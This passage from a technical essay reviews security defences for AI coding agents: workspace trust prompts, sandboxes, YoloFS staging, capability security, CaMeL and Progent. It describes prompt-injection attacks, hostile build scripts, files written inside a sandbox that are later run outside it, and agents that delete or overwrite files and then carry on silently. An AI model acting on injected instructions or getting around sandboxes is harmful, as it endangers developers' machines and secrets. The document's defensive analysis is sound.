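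The critics seem to have been right about the default. Someone who doesn't want to think about security can now ignore the banner and stay protected, whereas before they had to answer the dialog to see any of the code. Anthropic's testers mostly missed dangerous commands in prompts, and people are unlikely to do much better with a general warning about a whole folder.

However, Imms was right that a safer default can't help after someone clicks Trust, and a developer who wants to use an agent, a debugger or a terminal will soon have a reason to click it. The new design also resembles the one that failed in 2021. But it uses a banner instead of small icons, and it shows a dialog when the user tries to run a task or start debugging, so fewer people may think the editor is broken. The June release notes contain no usage figures that would show whether this is true.

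Makers of coding agents divide responsibility according to whether the user has trusted the project. Plaskett found that if an attacker's code runs before the user grants trust, vendors treat this as a vulnerability they must fix. If the user trusts a project whose settings start a harmful program, vendors hold the user responsible. Vendors are still expected to protect files outside the project and to make sure that their sandbox and network limits work. In 2026 Anthropic fixed cases in Claude Code where a project's settings could take effect before the user had answered the trust question, according to OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026).

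This division gives vendors a clear test for one group of flaws, but is much less clear to users. Plaskett writes that before the research, it was hard to tell which attacks vendors considered a consequence of the design and which they would fix. If a professional security researcher found this difficult, most developers probably don't know which risks they accept when they click Trust.

### How coding agents ask

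Products differ in whether they ask the question at all. The entries for Cursor describe its behaviour in May 2026.

| Product | What happens by default in a new folder |
| :-- | :-- |
| VS Code | Opens in Restricted Mode with a banner |
| Zed | Opens in Restricted Mode with an icon in the title bar |
| Claude Code | Shows a trust dialog when an interactive session starts |
| Codex | Doesn't load the project's hooks until the user trusts its configuration |
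| Cursor, terminal version | Shows a trust dialog |
| Cursor, editor | Treats the folder as trusted without asking |
| Gemini CLI | Doesn't ask unless the user has turned the feature on |

Cursor's editor is built on VS Code and includes workspace trust, but leaves it off. The feature is also optional in Google's Gemini CLI. When it is on, Gemini CLI prompts the user to decide whether to trust the folder before loading any of the project's configuration, according to Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders*.

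Zed withholds much the same things as VS Code, including project settings, tasks and tool servers. It also doesn't install or start language servers, the helper programs that provide features such as autocompletion, until the user trusts the project. If a user withdraws trust from all projects, Zed restarts to stop any programs that were started while the projects were trusted. It also saves a decision to stay in Restricted Mode, so that users aren't asked repeatedly until they grant trust.

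Claude Code saves the user's trust decision for each directory, except the home directory, where the decision lasts for only one session, probably because that directory tends to contain many unrelated projects and personal files. Claude Code shows a separate prompt for tool servers that a project defines.

These trust decisions apply only in the product where the developer makes them. A developer can keep a suspicious project restricted in VS Code, then open the same folder in another program that has its own trust prompt or none. Restricted Mode therefore protects the developer only from what VS Code itself would run.

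### Trusted authors can supply bad files

VS Code asks the user about a project's authors because it can't tell whether code is malicious, where it came from or what the user plans to do with it. The user often knows at least where the code came from. For example, Dias considers the developer's own code fine, an employer's code probably fine, and code from a random person online definitely not fine.

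This is a sensible use of the user's knowledge, but whether a file is dangerous depends on what it contains. A reliable team can accept a hostile change from an outside contributor or make an honest mistake in a build script, and most projects by strangers are probably harmless. The documentation says it is usually safe to trust projects from well-known organizations. That is a reasonable estimate of risk, but it doesn't show that any particular file is safe.

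An attacker can also influence what the user believes about the authors. In the attacks that Jamf described, a story about a job gave the victim a reason to open the project and to trust the people who sent it. The question "Do you trust the authors?" was therefore about something the attacker had already lied about.

Restricted Mode helps by letting a developer inspect the files before deciding whether to trust the project, but inspection is hard. Dias warned that attackers can use unusual Unicode characters to hide malicious code, and Imms noted that a hostile project's only malicious content might now be a prompt injection in a text file. To rule that out, a developer would have to check the project's documentation as carefully as its code.

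### One answer for many readers

When a user trusts a folder in VS Code, agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, project settings and extensions become available together. Someone who only wants to debug a program has to allow the rest as well. Microsoft says a single trust decision can also cover the tool servers a project defines, and that trusting something does not certify its actions as safe.

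In the Hacker News discussion, a researcher suggested that VS Code should warn users specifically when a project contains a tasks file. Imms objected that tasks are only one thing that trust enables, and said the editor can't list everything because extensions "could do all sorts of things". His objection is fair if the warning is presented as complete, but it also means that users are agreeing to something VS Code can't fully describe.

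The set of programs that read a folder's files can also grow after the user has chosen to trust it. VS Code itself has gained agents since 2021, and a folder trusted that year presumably counts as trusted for agents too. A user who had debuggers and code checkers in mind has in effect also agreed to let a language model read the project's files and act on them.

Claude Code's separate question about tool servers makes the decision more precise. Too many such questions would bring back the small warnings that VS Code gave up on. Separate questions seem most useful for files that can start programs and rarely change, because each question is then specific and users don't see it often.

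### Files that change after the answer

A trust decision usually applies to a location, and the files there can change. If a developer trusts a parent folder, any project they later download into it is trusted from the start. Dias and Imms recommend keeping trusted and unfamiliar projects in separate folders, which works well as long as the developer remembers to put each new project in the right one.

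Agents make this problem worse. VS Code allows them to run only in trusted folders, so everything they write inside the project goes into a folder that the user has already approved. For example, a developer might trust a project written by close colleagues. Months later, an agent working on the project could read a hostile web page and add a harmful line to a build script. The developer is still right to trust their colleagues, but the trust question did not cover the agent or the author of the web page.

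Colleagues can also introduce a harmful change later. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each declined to treat this as a security flaw, reasoning that trusting a folder includes trusting later changes to it. Anthropic expects users to rely on their normal development process, such as code review, while OpenAI was concerned that asking again after changes would tire users. Code review is a reasonable safeguard for colleagues' changes, but an agent's edit can take effect on the developer's machine before anyone else has seen it.

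For hooks, Codex does ask again. OpenAI's *Hooks* describes a check in addition to project trust:

1. If the project is untrusted, Codex ignores its hooks. Hooks from the user's own configuration still load.
2. Codex lists the hooks it has found and computes a hash of each definition. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes.
3. It compares each hash with the one it saved when the user last approved that hook.
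4. If a hook is new or has changed, Codex skips it and displays a warning at startup.
5. The user can then inspect the definition and decide whether to trust it.

The same review applies to hooks in the user's personal configuration and in add-ons, so installing an add-on does not approve its hooks. Hooks that a company's administrators supply are exempt, and an option skips the review for automated runs where someone has already checked the hooks.

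This is a better design for hooks than asking whether the user trusts the folder. The user approves the exact definition that Codex will run, whoever wrote it, and the approval no longer applies if an agent changes that definition. Ignoring the warning is also safe, because the hook then doesn't run. The user still has to understand the definition, but hooks seldom change, so these requests should be rare.

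Mindgard recommends a similar check for other configuration files that can start programs, and argues that it would cause few interruptions because such files often stay the same for months. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary source code and tests, which an agent may change dozens of times in an afternoon.

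## Sandboxes and the files that leave them

Source code and tests change too often for a developer to approve every version before it runs. A sandbox lets the agent run them without approval, while the operating system limits which files and networks they can reach. These limits hold even if the model misjudges a command or follows a prompt injection. But they apply only while a program runs inside the sandbox, and the files it writes can remain on disk after it stops.

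### One command inside a sandbox

Suppose an agent in Codex asks to run a project's tests on a Linux machine. Codex starts the test runner through bubblewrap, a tool that sets up a restricted environment and launches a program inside it. The process is roughly as follows:

1. Bubblewrap gives the command its own view of the file system, in which every file is read-only.
2. It makes the project folder and temporary folders writable.
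3. It makes the protected paths inside the project read-only again.
4. Codex sets a flag that stops the command from gaining extra privileges.
5. Codex installs a seccomp filter, which the kernel checks whenever the command makes a system call (a request to the kernel, for example to open a network connection). With network access off, which is the default, the filter blocks such connections.
6. The test runner starts, and every program it launches inherits the same limits.

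On a Mac, Codex runs the command under Seatbelt with a profile, a set of rules that the operating system enforces while the command runs. On either system, the tests can save a log in the project folder but get an error if they try to save a file in the developer's home folder.

Sandboxes often restrict reading less than writing. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold passwords, unless the user blocks them. Anthropic therefore says a sandbox needs both file and network limits. With open network access, a hostile command could send a login key to a stranger. If it could write anywhere, it could tamper with the system to gain network access.

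In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each site's name against a list. The list starts empty, and in Manual mode the user decides whether to allow each new site. The proxy can also protect passwords. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real password in requests to approved sites. But by default the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so approving a large site where anyone can post may still give an attacker a way to get data out.

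System-call filtering can also keep a sandboxed command from reaching more powerful programs on the same machine. Docker, a tool for running containers, has a background service that accepts requests through a local socket. Anthropic warns that a command with access to this socket effectively has access to the whole machine, because the service can do things the command can't. On Linux, Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks such sockets. Without this kind of limit, a sandboxed command could use a more powerful program as a confused deputy, even if it never wrote a file.

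### When Codex has to ask

Codex's sandbox mode and approval policy are separate settings, so users can combine them in different ways. OpenAI lists these among the common combinations:

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Workspace-write | On request | Codex edits files and runs commands in the project, and asks before leaving it or using the network |
| Read-only | On request | Codex reads files, and asks before editing, running commands or using the network |
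| Read-only | Never | Codex can only read, and never asks |
| Full access | Never | Codex has no sandbox and never asks |

Turning off approvals therefore doesn't have to give the agent more access. An automated job with read-only access can inspect a project overnight with nobody there to answer questions, and any attempt it makes to change a file will fail.

The main benefit for users is fewer interruptions. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic reported that adding a sandbox to Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84%. But some legitimate commands fail in a sandbox. Anthropic lists several tools that don't work in its sandbox, including Docker and, on a Mac, some Git connections. Most database programs can't connect from inside it either, because they don't use the proxy.

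When a command fails this way, Codex and Claude Code can offer to run it again outside the sandbox. The user then has to judge the command from its text, just as they would without a sandbox. In Claude Code, a rule that already allows the command also approves the unsandboxed retry, so the user may not see a prompt. Users and administrators can turn these retries off, but then they have to run incompatible commands themselves or make specific exceptions.

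OpenAI's own staff can't select full access for Codex, and Codex needs approval to contact unfamiliar sites (OpenAI, 2026). But OpenAI lets Codex run some common commands outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that only view code changes on GitHub. This avoids interrupting everyday work, but OpenAI has to choose those commands carefully.

### Containers and virtual machines

Some sandboxes cover only part of the agent. Claude Code's applies to shell commands, and Zed's to the agent's terminal and the tool that fetches web pages. Users who want to confine the entire agent need a different setup. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares the options for Claude Code:

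| Approach | What it isolates | Setup effort |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Built-in sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | Minimal to low |
| Standalone sandbox runtime | The whole Claude Code process, including file tools, hooks and tool servers | Low |
| Container | The development environment | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | The operating system | High |
| Cloud session | An operating system on Anthropic's servers | None, but needs a subscription |

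A container has its own files and processes but normally shares the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs each agent in a small virtual machine with a separate copy of Docker's service. The agent can build and run containers there without access to the service on the developer's machine. A proxy on the host adds passwords for AI services to outgoing requests, so the passwords don't have to be stored in the virtual machine.

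A container or virtual machine can also be disposable. The chat product claude.ai runs code in a temporary container that has no access to the user's files, according to InfoQ. Codex's cloud version uses a container on OpenAI's servers. During setup, it can use the network to install software and has access to any passwords the user has supplied. OpenAI removes those passwords before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user allows network access.

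If nobody copies anything out of a disposable environment, a hostile file disappears with it. But a developer usually wants the agent's code, so some files have to leave. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, according to its *Beyond permission prompts*, a proxy checks the agent's Git traffic and ensures that it sends changes only to the session's intended branch (a separate line of work in the project). This protects the project's other branches, but the changes can still contain a harmful build script.

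### The file outlives the sandbox

A sandbox around the agent would not have changed what happened with the test script that printed the date, because the agent could still have edited the script in the project folder and the sandbox would not have affected the developer's terminal. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes July 2026 research in which programs on developers' machines acted on files that sandboxed agents had written, and reports that vendors have fixed most of the flaws.

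Using a virtual machine doesn't remove this limit. In Docker's product, the agent and the developer share the project folder by default, and the agent's changes appear immediately on the developer's machine. Docker says this setup has "no boundary" between the agent's edits and the developer's files.

An exception to the sandbox can create the same problem during a session. Anthropic warns that if a user lets a tool run outside the sandbox and that tool acts on a file in the project, the agent can change the file and then run the tool. The exception therefore gives the agent control over what the tool does, even though the user may think of it as permission to run one trusted program.

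### YoloFS

One response is to keep an agent's changes from reaching programs outside the sandbox until the user accepts them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes YoloFS, an experimental Linux file system that does this. The name refers to "YOLO mode", a common nickname for running an agent without approvals.

Zhong and colleagues first studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of which 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting or otherwise changing files was the most common problem among those 207 (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). Where the reports gave enough detail to tell, in 68% of cases the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and 40% of cases involved damage that nobody could fully repair. These figures don't show how often agents cause harm,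 because people rarely post about sessions that went well.

Of the 290 reports, 41 involved a sandbox that didn't suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate tests and builds, which led users to turn them off. Others worked as intended but still let the agent delete valuable files inside the project. The researchers concluded that users and agents need a way to see how a command changed files, which is often unclear from its text, and to undo the changes.

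YoloFS sits between the agent and the ordinary file system. It redirects every change to a separate staging area, so the agent sees its own changes while the original files stay as they were. An earlier draft by Zhong and colleagues explains how it handles each operation:

| What the agent does | What YoloFS stores | What happens to the original |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Changes a file | A copy with the changes | It keeps its old contents |
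| Creates a file | The new file, in the staging area | There is no original |
| Renames a file | A note linking the new name to the original | It keeps its old name |
| Deletes a file | A marker that hides the file from the agent | It stays on the disk |

When the agent opens a file, YoloFS uses the staged version if there is one and the original otherwise. It records the changes in order in a journal. The user can compare the staged files with the originals, then commit the changes, discard them or leave them staged. Committing repeats the journal's operations on the original files.

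YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each operation, so an agent that notices a mistake can return to an earlier state. If the agent returns from the fifth snapshot to the second, the later ones remain available for the user to inspect and for the agent to return to. To preserve the snapshots, YoloFS numbers each staged file according to when the agent created it. If the agent changes a file from before the latest snapshot, YoloFS makes a new copy and leaves the old one unchanged.

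Undoing a change doesn't help if the agent has read a password and sent it to someone. YoloFS therefore also checks permissions before each access. A file or folder can have one of five settings: allow, read-only, deny, hidden or ask. A rule for a specific file overrides one for the folder that contains it. If no rule applies, YoloFS asks the user about the path and can save the answer for the whole folder. The answer applies to any command that tries to use those files, so the agent can't get around it by rewording the command.

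### How well YoloFS worked

The researchers built 11 small projects in which an ordinary-looking command had a destructive side effect. A code formatter deleted documentation, for example, and a code checker deleted source files. Some commands used a script that the agent could easily read, while others hid the behaviour behind several scripts or in a compiled program. After each command, YoloFS gave Claude Code a list of the files that had changed. The researchers didn't tell the agent to look for damage.

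Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 of the 11 tasks. For example, when the code checker deleted two files, the agent reasoned that this "seems unusual for a linting tool" and restored them. It accepted the damage in the other three because it decided that the result was a normal part of the job. One of these ran a deployment script that copied the source folder to a new location and deleted the original, and the other two replaced configuration settings. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

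Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. In all 11, Codex's sandbox blocked the command, and Codex asked the user to let it retry outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues argue that a user would probably approve, since the request didn't show what the command would do. They didn't test this with real users, though it is plausible given how often people approve prompts.

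The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file. They counted how often the user had to respond before the agent could continue.

| Setup | Tasks completed | User responses per task |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

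YoloFS roughly halved the number of interruptions in Claude Code but did no better than Codex's sandbox. The count appears to leave out the final review, since the agent can finish its task before the user decides whether to commit. YoloFS may therefore save the user less time than the table suggests.

In a test that repeatedly edited and rebuilt the Linux kernel, YoloFS was about as fast as the ordinary file system, apart from taking 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. *Fork, Explore, Commit*, a February 2026 paper, describes an alternative called BranchFS, which lets an agent try several approaches in separate copies of a project and keep the first one that succeeds. The paper says that BranchFS needs no administrator rights, whereas YoloFS requires a kernel module, an add-on to the core of the operating system. But BranchFS was much slower in Zhong and colleagues' tests,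 and a bug stopped it from getting past the first kernel build.

In these experiments, the researchers tested YoloFS with only one agent and model, on 11 projects of just 10 to 41 lines of code. YoloFS runs only on Linux, and it can't reverse a sent email or a change to a remote database. The researchers leave such effects to other defences.

A more important limit for deferred execution is that the damage in all 11 tasks was deleted, moved or overwritten files. An agent can recognise that a code checker shouldn't delete source code, but a harmful line in a build script may look like part of the requested work. Claude Code accepted the damage in three tasks, which suggests that it would often miss such a line. Staging would still help, because the developer's ordinary terminal and editor would use the original script until the developer committed the change. After that, the new script would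 run with all the usual rights.

### What each response costs

Vendors and researchers have proposed several ways to deal with files that leave a sandbox. These methods can be combined, but each makes the agent less convenient to use in a different way.

Making sensitive paths read-only stops a harmful change before any outside program can act on it, but ordinary operations sometimes need to change those files. According to Anthropic's documentation, merging changes or switching branches in Git can fail if Git has to replace a protected file. The user then has to approve a retry outside the sandbox or run the command by hand.

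**Later steps can run in the same isolation.** A developer can build and test the agent's code inside the container or virtual machine where the agent wrote it. A harmful test script then has no more access when the developer runs it than when the agent did. VS Code can open a project inside a container, which extends this protection to tasks that the editor starts there. However, someone has to set up and maintain the environment, and tools that need a graphics card or a local database may need extra work. Passwords can also accumulate in the container. OpenAI warns that if the agent runs in a container with full access, a hostile project could steal anything available inside it, including the user's Codex login.

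Docker's clone mode stages changes more simply than YoloFS does. The agent works on its own copy of a Git project inside the virtual machine and can't change the original. The developer fetches the agent's commits and decides which to merge. Any Git hooks the agent adds to its copy stay in the virtual machine. The agent can still read everything in the original project folder, including any passwords, and the developer can't watch its edits appear in the usual editor. If other people or agents change the same code in the meantime, someone may have to resolve conflicts.

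*Aegis OS* (2026) adds a check to staging. Before it copies an agent's changes to the real project, it can merge them with other agents' work and run a test command in the sandbox. This can catch two edits that work separately but fail together. It protects less against attacks, because harmful code can pass the tests.

**Reviewing changes as they leave.** Anthropic, like Docker, recommends a review. It suggests checking the writable folders after an unattended session. Review is the only one of these responses that directly addresses harmful source code, but it is also the most work for the developer. The Linux kernel test produced more than 100,000 changed files, too many for anyone to read, though most were presumably build output. A useful review tool has to separate generated files from code that a person needs to check, and present other kinds of file clearly. *StagedWorkspace* (2026),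 a similar system for office work, shows changes to individual spreadsheet cells and presentation slides.

For ordinary programming, something like Docker's clone mode seems the best compromise. The agent can edit and test freely inside the virtual machine, and the developer reviews its commits much as they would a colleague's. Until then, no program outside the virtual machine acts on the agent's files. A developer who wants to see each edit immediately may prefer a shared folder, but should then build and test inside the virtual machine too.

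Review will miss some harmful changes, so it also matters what the programs that later run the code can access. If a build server holds the password for publishing a release, a bad script that gets through review can use it. A server that only runs tests doesn't need that password, and without it the same script could do much less damage.

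## Capability-based security

A build server without the publishing password can't publish anything, whatever its build script contains. Capability-based security extends this idea to every program, which starts with access to nothing and receives a capability for each thing it needs. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and grants the right to use it. The approach dates from the 1960s, and its supporters often explain it with the story of a lost billing file.

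### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

Norm Hardy told the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" and says he changed inessential details.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system folder. Users could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output.
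2. Staff changed the compiler to record which language features people used. It stored these statistics in the same system folder, so they gave it permission to write any file there.
3. The folder also held the company's billing records.
4. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission and agreed.
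6. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for the user but used its own authority where it should have used the user's. It had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the special permission for the folder, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. The special permission was a case of what is now known as ambient authority, which applies automatically to anything a program requests, so it took effect even though the user had supplied only a file name.

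Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in the system folder, but some users had good reason to put output there. It could refuse to write only to the billing file, but the folder held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Lists of protected paths have the same weakness. The code that wrote debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler an extra permission.

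Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. Some programs soon needed more than two, and other things besides files needed protecting. By Hardy's last count, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Another possible fix is to allow an action only if everyone involved has permission to do it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits an agent to the permissions shared by the whole chain of people and programs it acts for. At Tymshare, this would have protected the billing file. But it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics unless every user could write to the statistics file, which needed protection too.

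Agents can be confused deputies in much the same way as the compiler. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to list everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. If the agent answers, it uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. Prompt injection is harder to recognise as a confused deputy problem, because the user may be entitled to do everything the agent does, and the person without permission is whoever wrote the hostile web page the agent read.

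### Passing the right along with the name

In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a single capability, for the statistics file, instead of a general permission for the folder. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a second capability, for the output file. The compiler uses the first when it writes statistics and the second when it writes debugging output, so it always indicates whose authority it is using. The user has no capability for the billing file, so they can't make the compiler write to it by supplying its name.

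Unix file descriptors are close to capabilities. When a program opens a file, the kernel checks the program's permission once and returns a descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file. The kernel keeps the list of what each number refers to, so a program can't reach a new file by guessing a number. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, apply descriptors to Hardy's problem. A launcher program with little authority opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the user names the billing file, the launcher's request to open it fails.

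Capabilities let a programmer keep the user's authority separate from the program's own, but a program can still misuse them if the programmer doesn't do this. Suppose the compiler let users choose the output descriptor by typing its number. A user could enter the number for the statistics file, and the compiler would again use its own authority to write to it.

### Capsicum

Ordinary Unix programs can open files by name as well as use descriptors, so their ambient authority remains. Capsicum, which researchers at the University of Cambridge and Google introduced in 2010, lets a program give it up. It is part of the FreeBSD operating system. A program that converts images might use it like this:

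1. The program opens the original image and the output file while it still has its usual access.
2. It limits the first descriptor to reading and the second to writing. It can remove rights from a descriptor but can't add them back.
3. It enters capability mode. From then on, the kernel refuses any request that names something by a global name, such as a full file path or a network address. The program can't leave this mode, and any program it starts is in it too.
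4. Only then does it read the image.

If the image exploits a bug in the converter, the attacker gets one readable file and one writable file. Other programs can still pass the converter new descriptors. With a descriptor for a folder, it can open files inside that folder but nothing above it.

Removing rights from a capability before passing it on is called narrowing, or attenuation. The holder can make a weaker capability but never a stronger one, so a chain of helpers can't end up with more access than the first helper had. Programs using Capsicum pass each other specific access as they need it, whereas Codex's harness sets the sandbox's limits on a command's files and network from outside.

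Some researchers apply the same discipline to code that agents write. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent submits programs in a restricted form of Scala. The code can reach files, processes and the network only through one library, and the compiler checks which capabilities it uses before the program runs. The restricted form leaves out features that could hide a capability from the compiler. *LACUNA* (2026) uses similar checks on code that a model writes to fill a gap in an existing program. If that part of the program has no capability for a file, the compiler rejects any generated code that tries to use that file.

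### CaMeL

In 2023 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, proposed using two models to keep the user's request separate from outside text. A privileged model receives the request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails, files and web pages, and has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's answers but never receives their text.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the model may return the attacker's address, and the agent will send the document there even though its plan is correct. The group's system, CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also checks the data.

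Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through a similar request, to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about a meeting:

1. The privileged model receives the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder.
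2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the text came from an untrusted source.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and must answer in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool. If the address is not one the user already trusts, it can ask the user to approve the message.

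An instruction hidden in the email may change the address, which the policy is meant to catch, but it can't add a step to the program.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two records that CaMeL attaches to each value. *Sources* lists where the value came from, and *Readers* lists who may see it. For example, only the user and the invited guests might be allowed to read the details of a private calendar event. Each tool's policy is a small Python function that receives the proposed call with these records and allows or denies the call. A policy could therefore let the agent email the details to a guest but not to a stranger.

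CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but unlike Hardy's, they are tags that the interpreter checks. Holding one does not by itself give a program the right to do anything, so in that respect they are closer to information-flow labels. But CaMeL shares Hardy's aim of keeping two sources of authority separate, since only the user's request can determine which tools the agent uses.

### What CaMeL costs

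AgentDojo, the benchmark that most of these researchers use, has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Testers can add hostile instructions to the material the agent reads. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), an early version of the CaMeL paper reported that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks.

CaMeL completed fewer tasks in some later tests. In *SecureClaw* (2026), it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. That test used an adapted version of CaMeL and came from the developers of a competing defence, so it may understate what CaMeL can do. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, it completed 49 tasks. The policies blocked at least 17 others without any attack. In another 22, the program did not do what the user wanted, though a stronger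 model might reduce that number.

The policies account for a good part of the drop in the number of tasks CaMeL completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands report in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that turning them on halved the number of banking tasks it completed. CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median task, it needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as an agent with no defence.

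CaMeL still lowers task success with newer models, but by less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that several agents carried out together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests used no data policies, so these losses came from other parts of CaMeL's design. Most failures occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing the data.

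This is a serious limit for programming. When a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, the next file to open usually depends on what the last one contained. A CaMeL program can include branches the model wrote in advance, but the agent can't add a new kind of step after reading the code. The problem is worse if the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, because then the untrusted text is supposed to determine the plan.

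*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 in AgentDojo, and about half of each plan covered situations that never came up. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models working without the restriction. Useful policies were also hard to write, because one click might close a notice and another might delete a file. An attacker could not add steps to the plan but could display a fake cookie notice. The plan already included a click for dealing with real notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and was taken to a hostile site.

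CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a variable only if a secret condition holds. If the change happens, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. If it doesn't, the variable stays marked as public, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. An outside attacker can't write the program, so they could probably exploit this only if the plan already contained such a pattern. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a system whose tracking they proved sound with computer-checked proofs. It did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

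CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "confirm which computer is infected before disconnecting it". CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the whole program into a diagram of possible steps before it runs and checks the diagram against rules about their order. In a security-office example with seven unsafe plans, it caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to show what CaMeL could not express, so the score is weak evidence of how well CaMeLoT would do in everyday work. A rule of this kind could prevent an agent from editing a script and then running it without review, but it could not cover a developer who runs the script an hour later, because that step is not in the agent's program.

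Someone also has to write the policies. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation, along with the risk that users will tire of approving actions. Tallam and Miller point out that a company with hundreds of tools would need hundreds of policy functions, which could easily become inconsistent. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, add that CaMeL builds its policies into the system and that nobody has yet extended it to let individual users set their own.

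### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives up some of CaMeL's protection to let an agent plan as it goes. Progent checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool, puts conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the call. Progent blocks any call that no rule matches. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

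In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. The first rules allow the agent only to search for Alice's email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that allow the agent to read those emails and post on Slack. This expands what the agent can do, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes limiting posts to that name. This narrows what the agent can do, so it takes effect automatically.
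4. One of the emails tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the model falls for this and proposes a rule to allow it, that is another expansion, and the approver can refuse.

Progent uses a solver, a program that checks logical conditions, rather than a model to tell whether new rules narrow or expand an agent's permissions. New rules take effect automatically only if the current rules already allow every tool call that the new ones allow, which the solver can decide exactly. The agent's permissions can therefore shrink automatically but grow only with approval, much as the holder of a capability can narrow it but not widen it.

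With GPT-4o, Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, it approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of proposed changes were expansions, so a user would see few requests. The results were less favourable in *SecureClaw*'s adapted test, where 24 of 629 attacks succeeded against Progent and none against CaMeL, but Progent completed 59 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) measured Progent's running time at about 1.2 times that of an undefended agent.

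Progent does not track where an argument came from. If the rules let the agent post a summary on Slack, a hostile email can still influence what the summary says. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only the access a task needs, and many harmful edits to source code would be attacks of this kind.

### A narrow permission to write a script

Even an agent whose only capability is to write the project's test script can cause deferred execution. When the developer runs the tests, a harmful line in the script can access everything the developer's account can.

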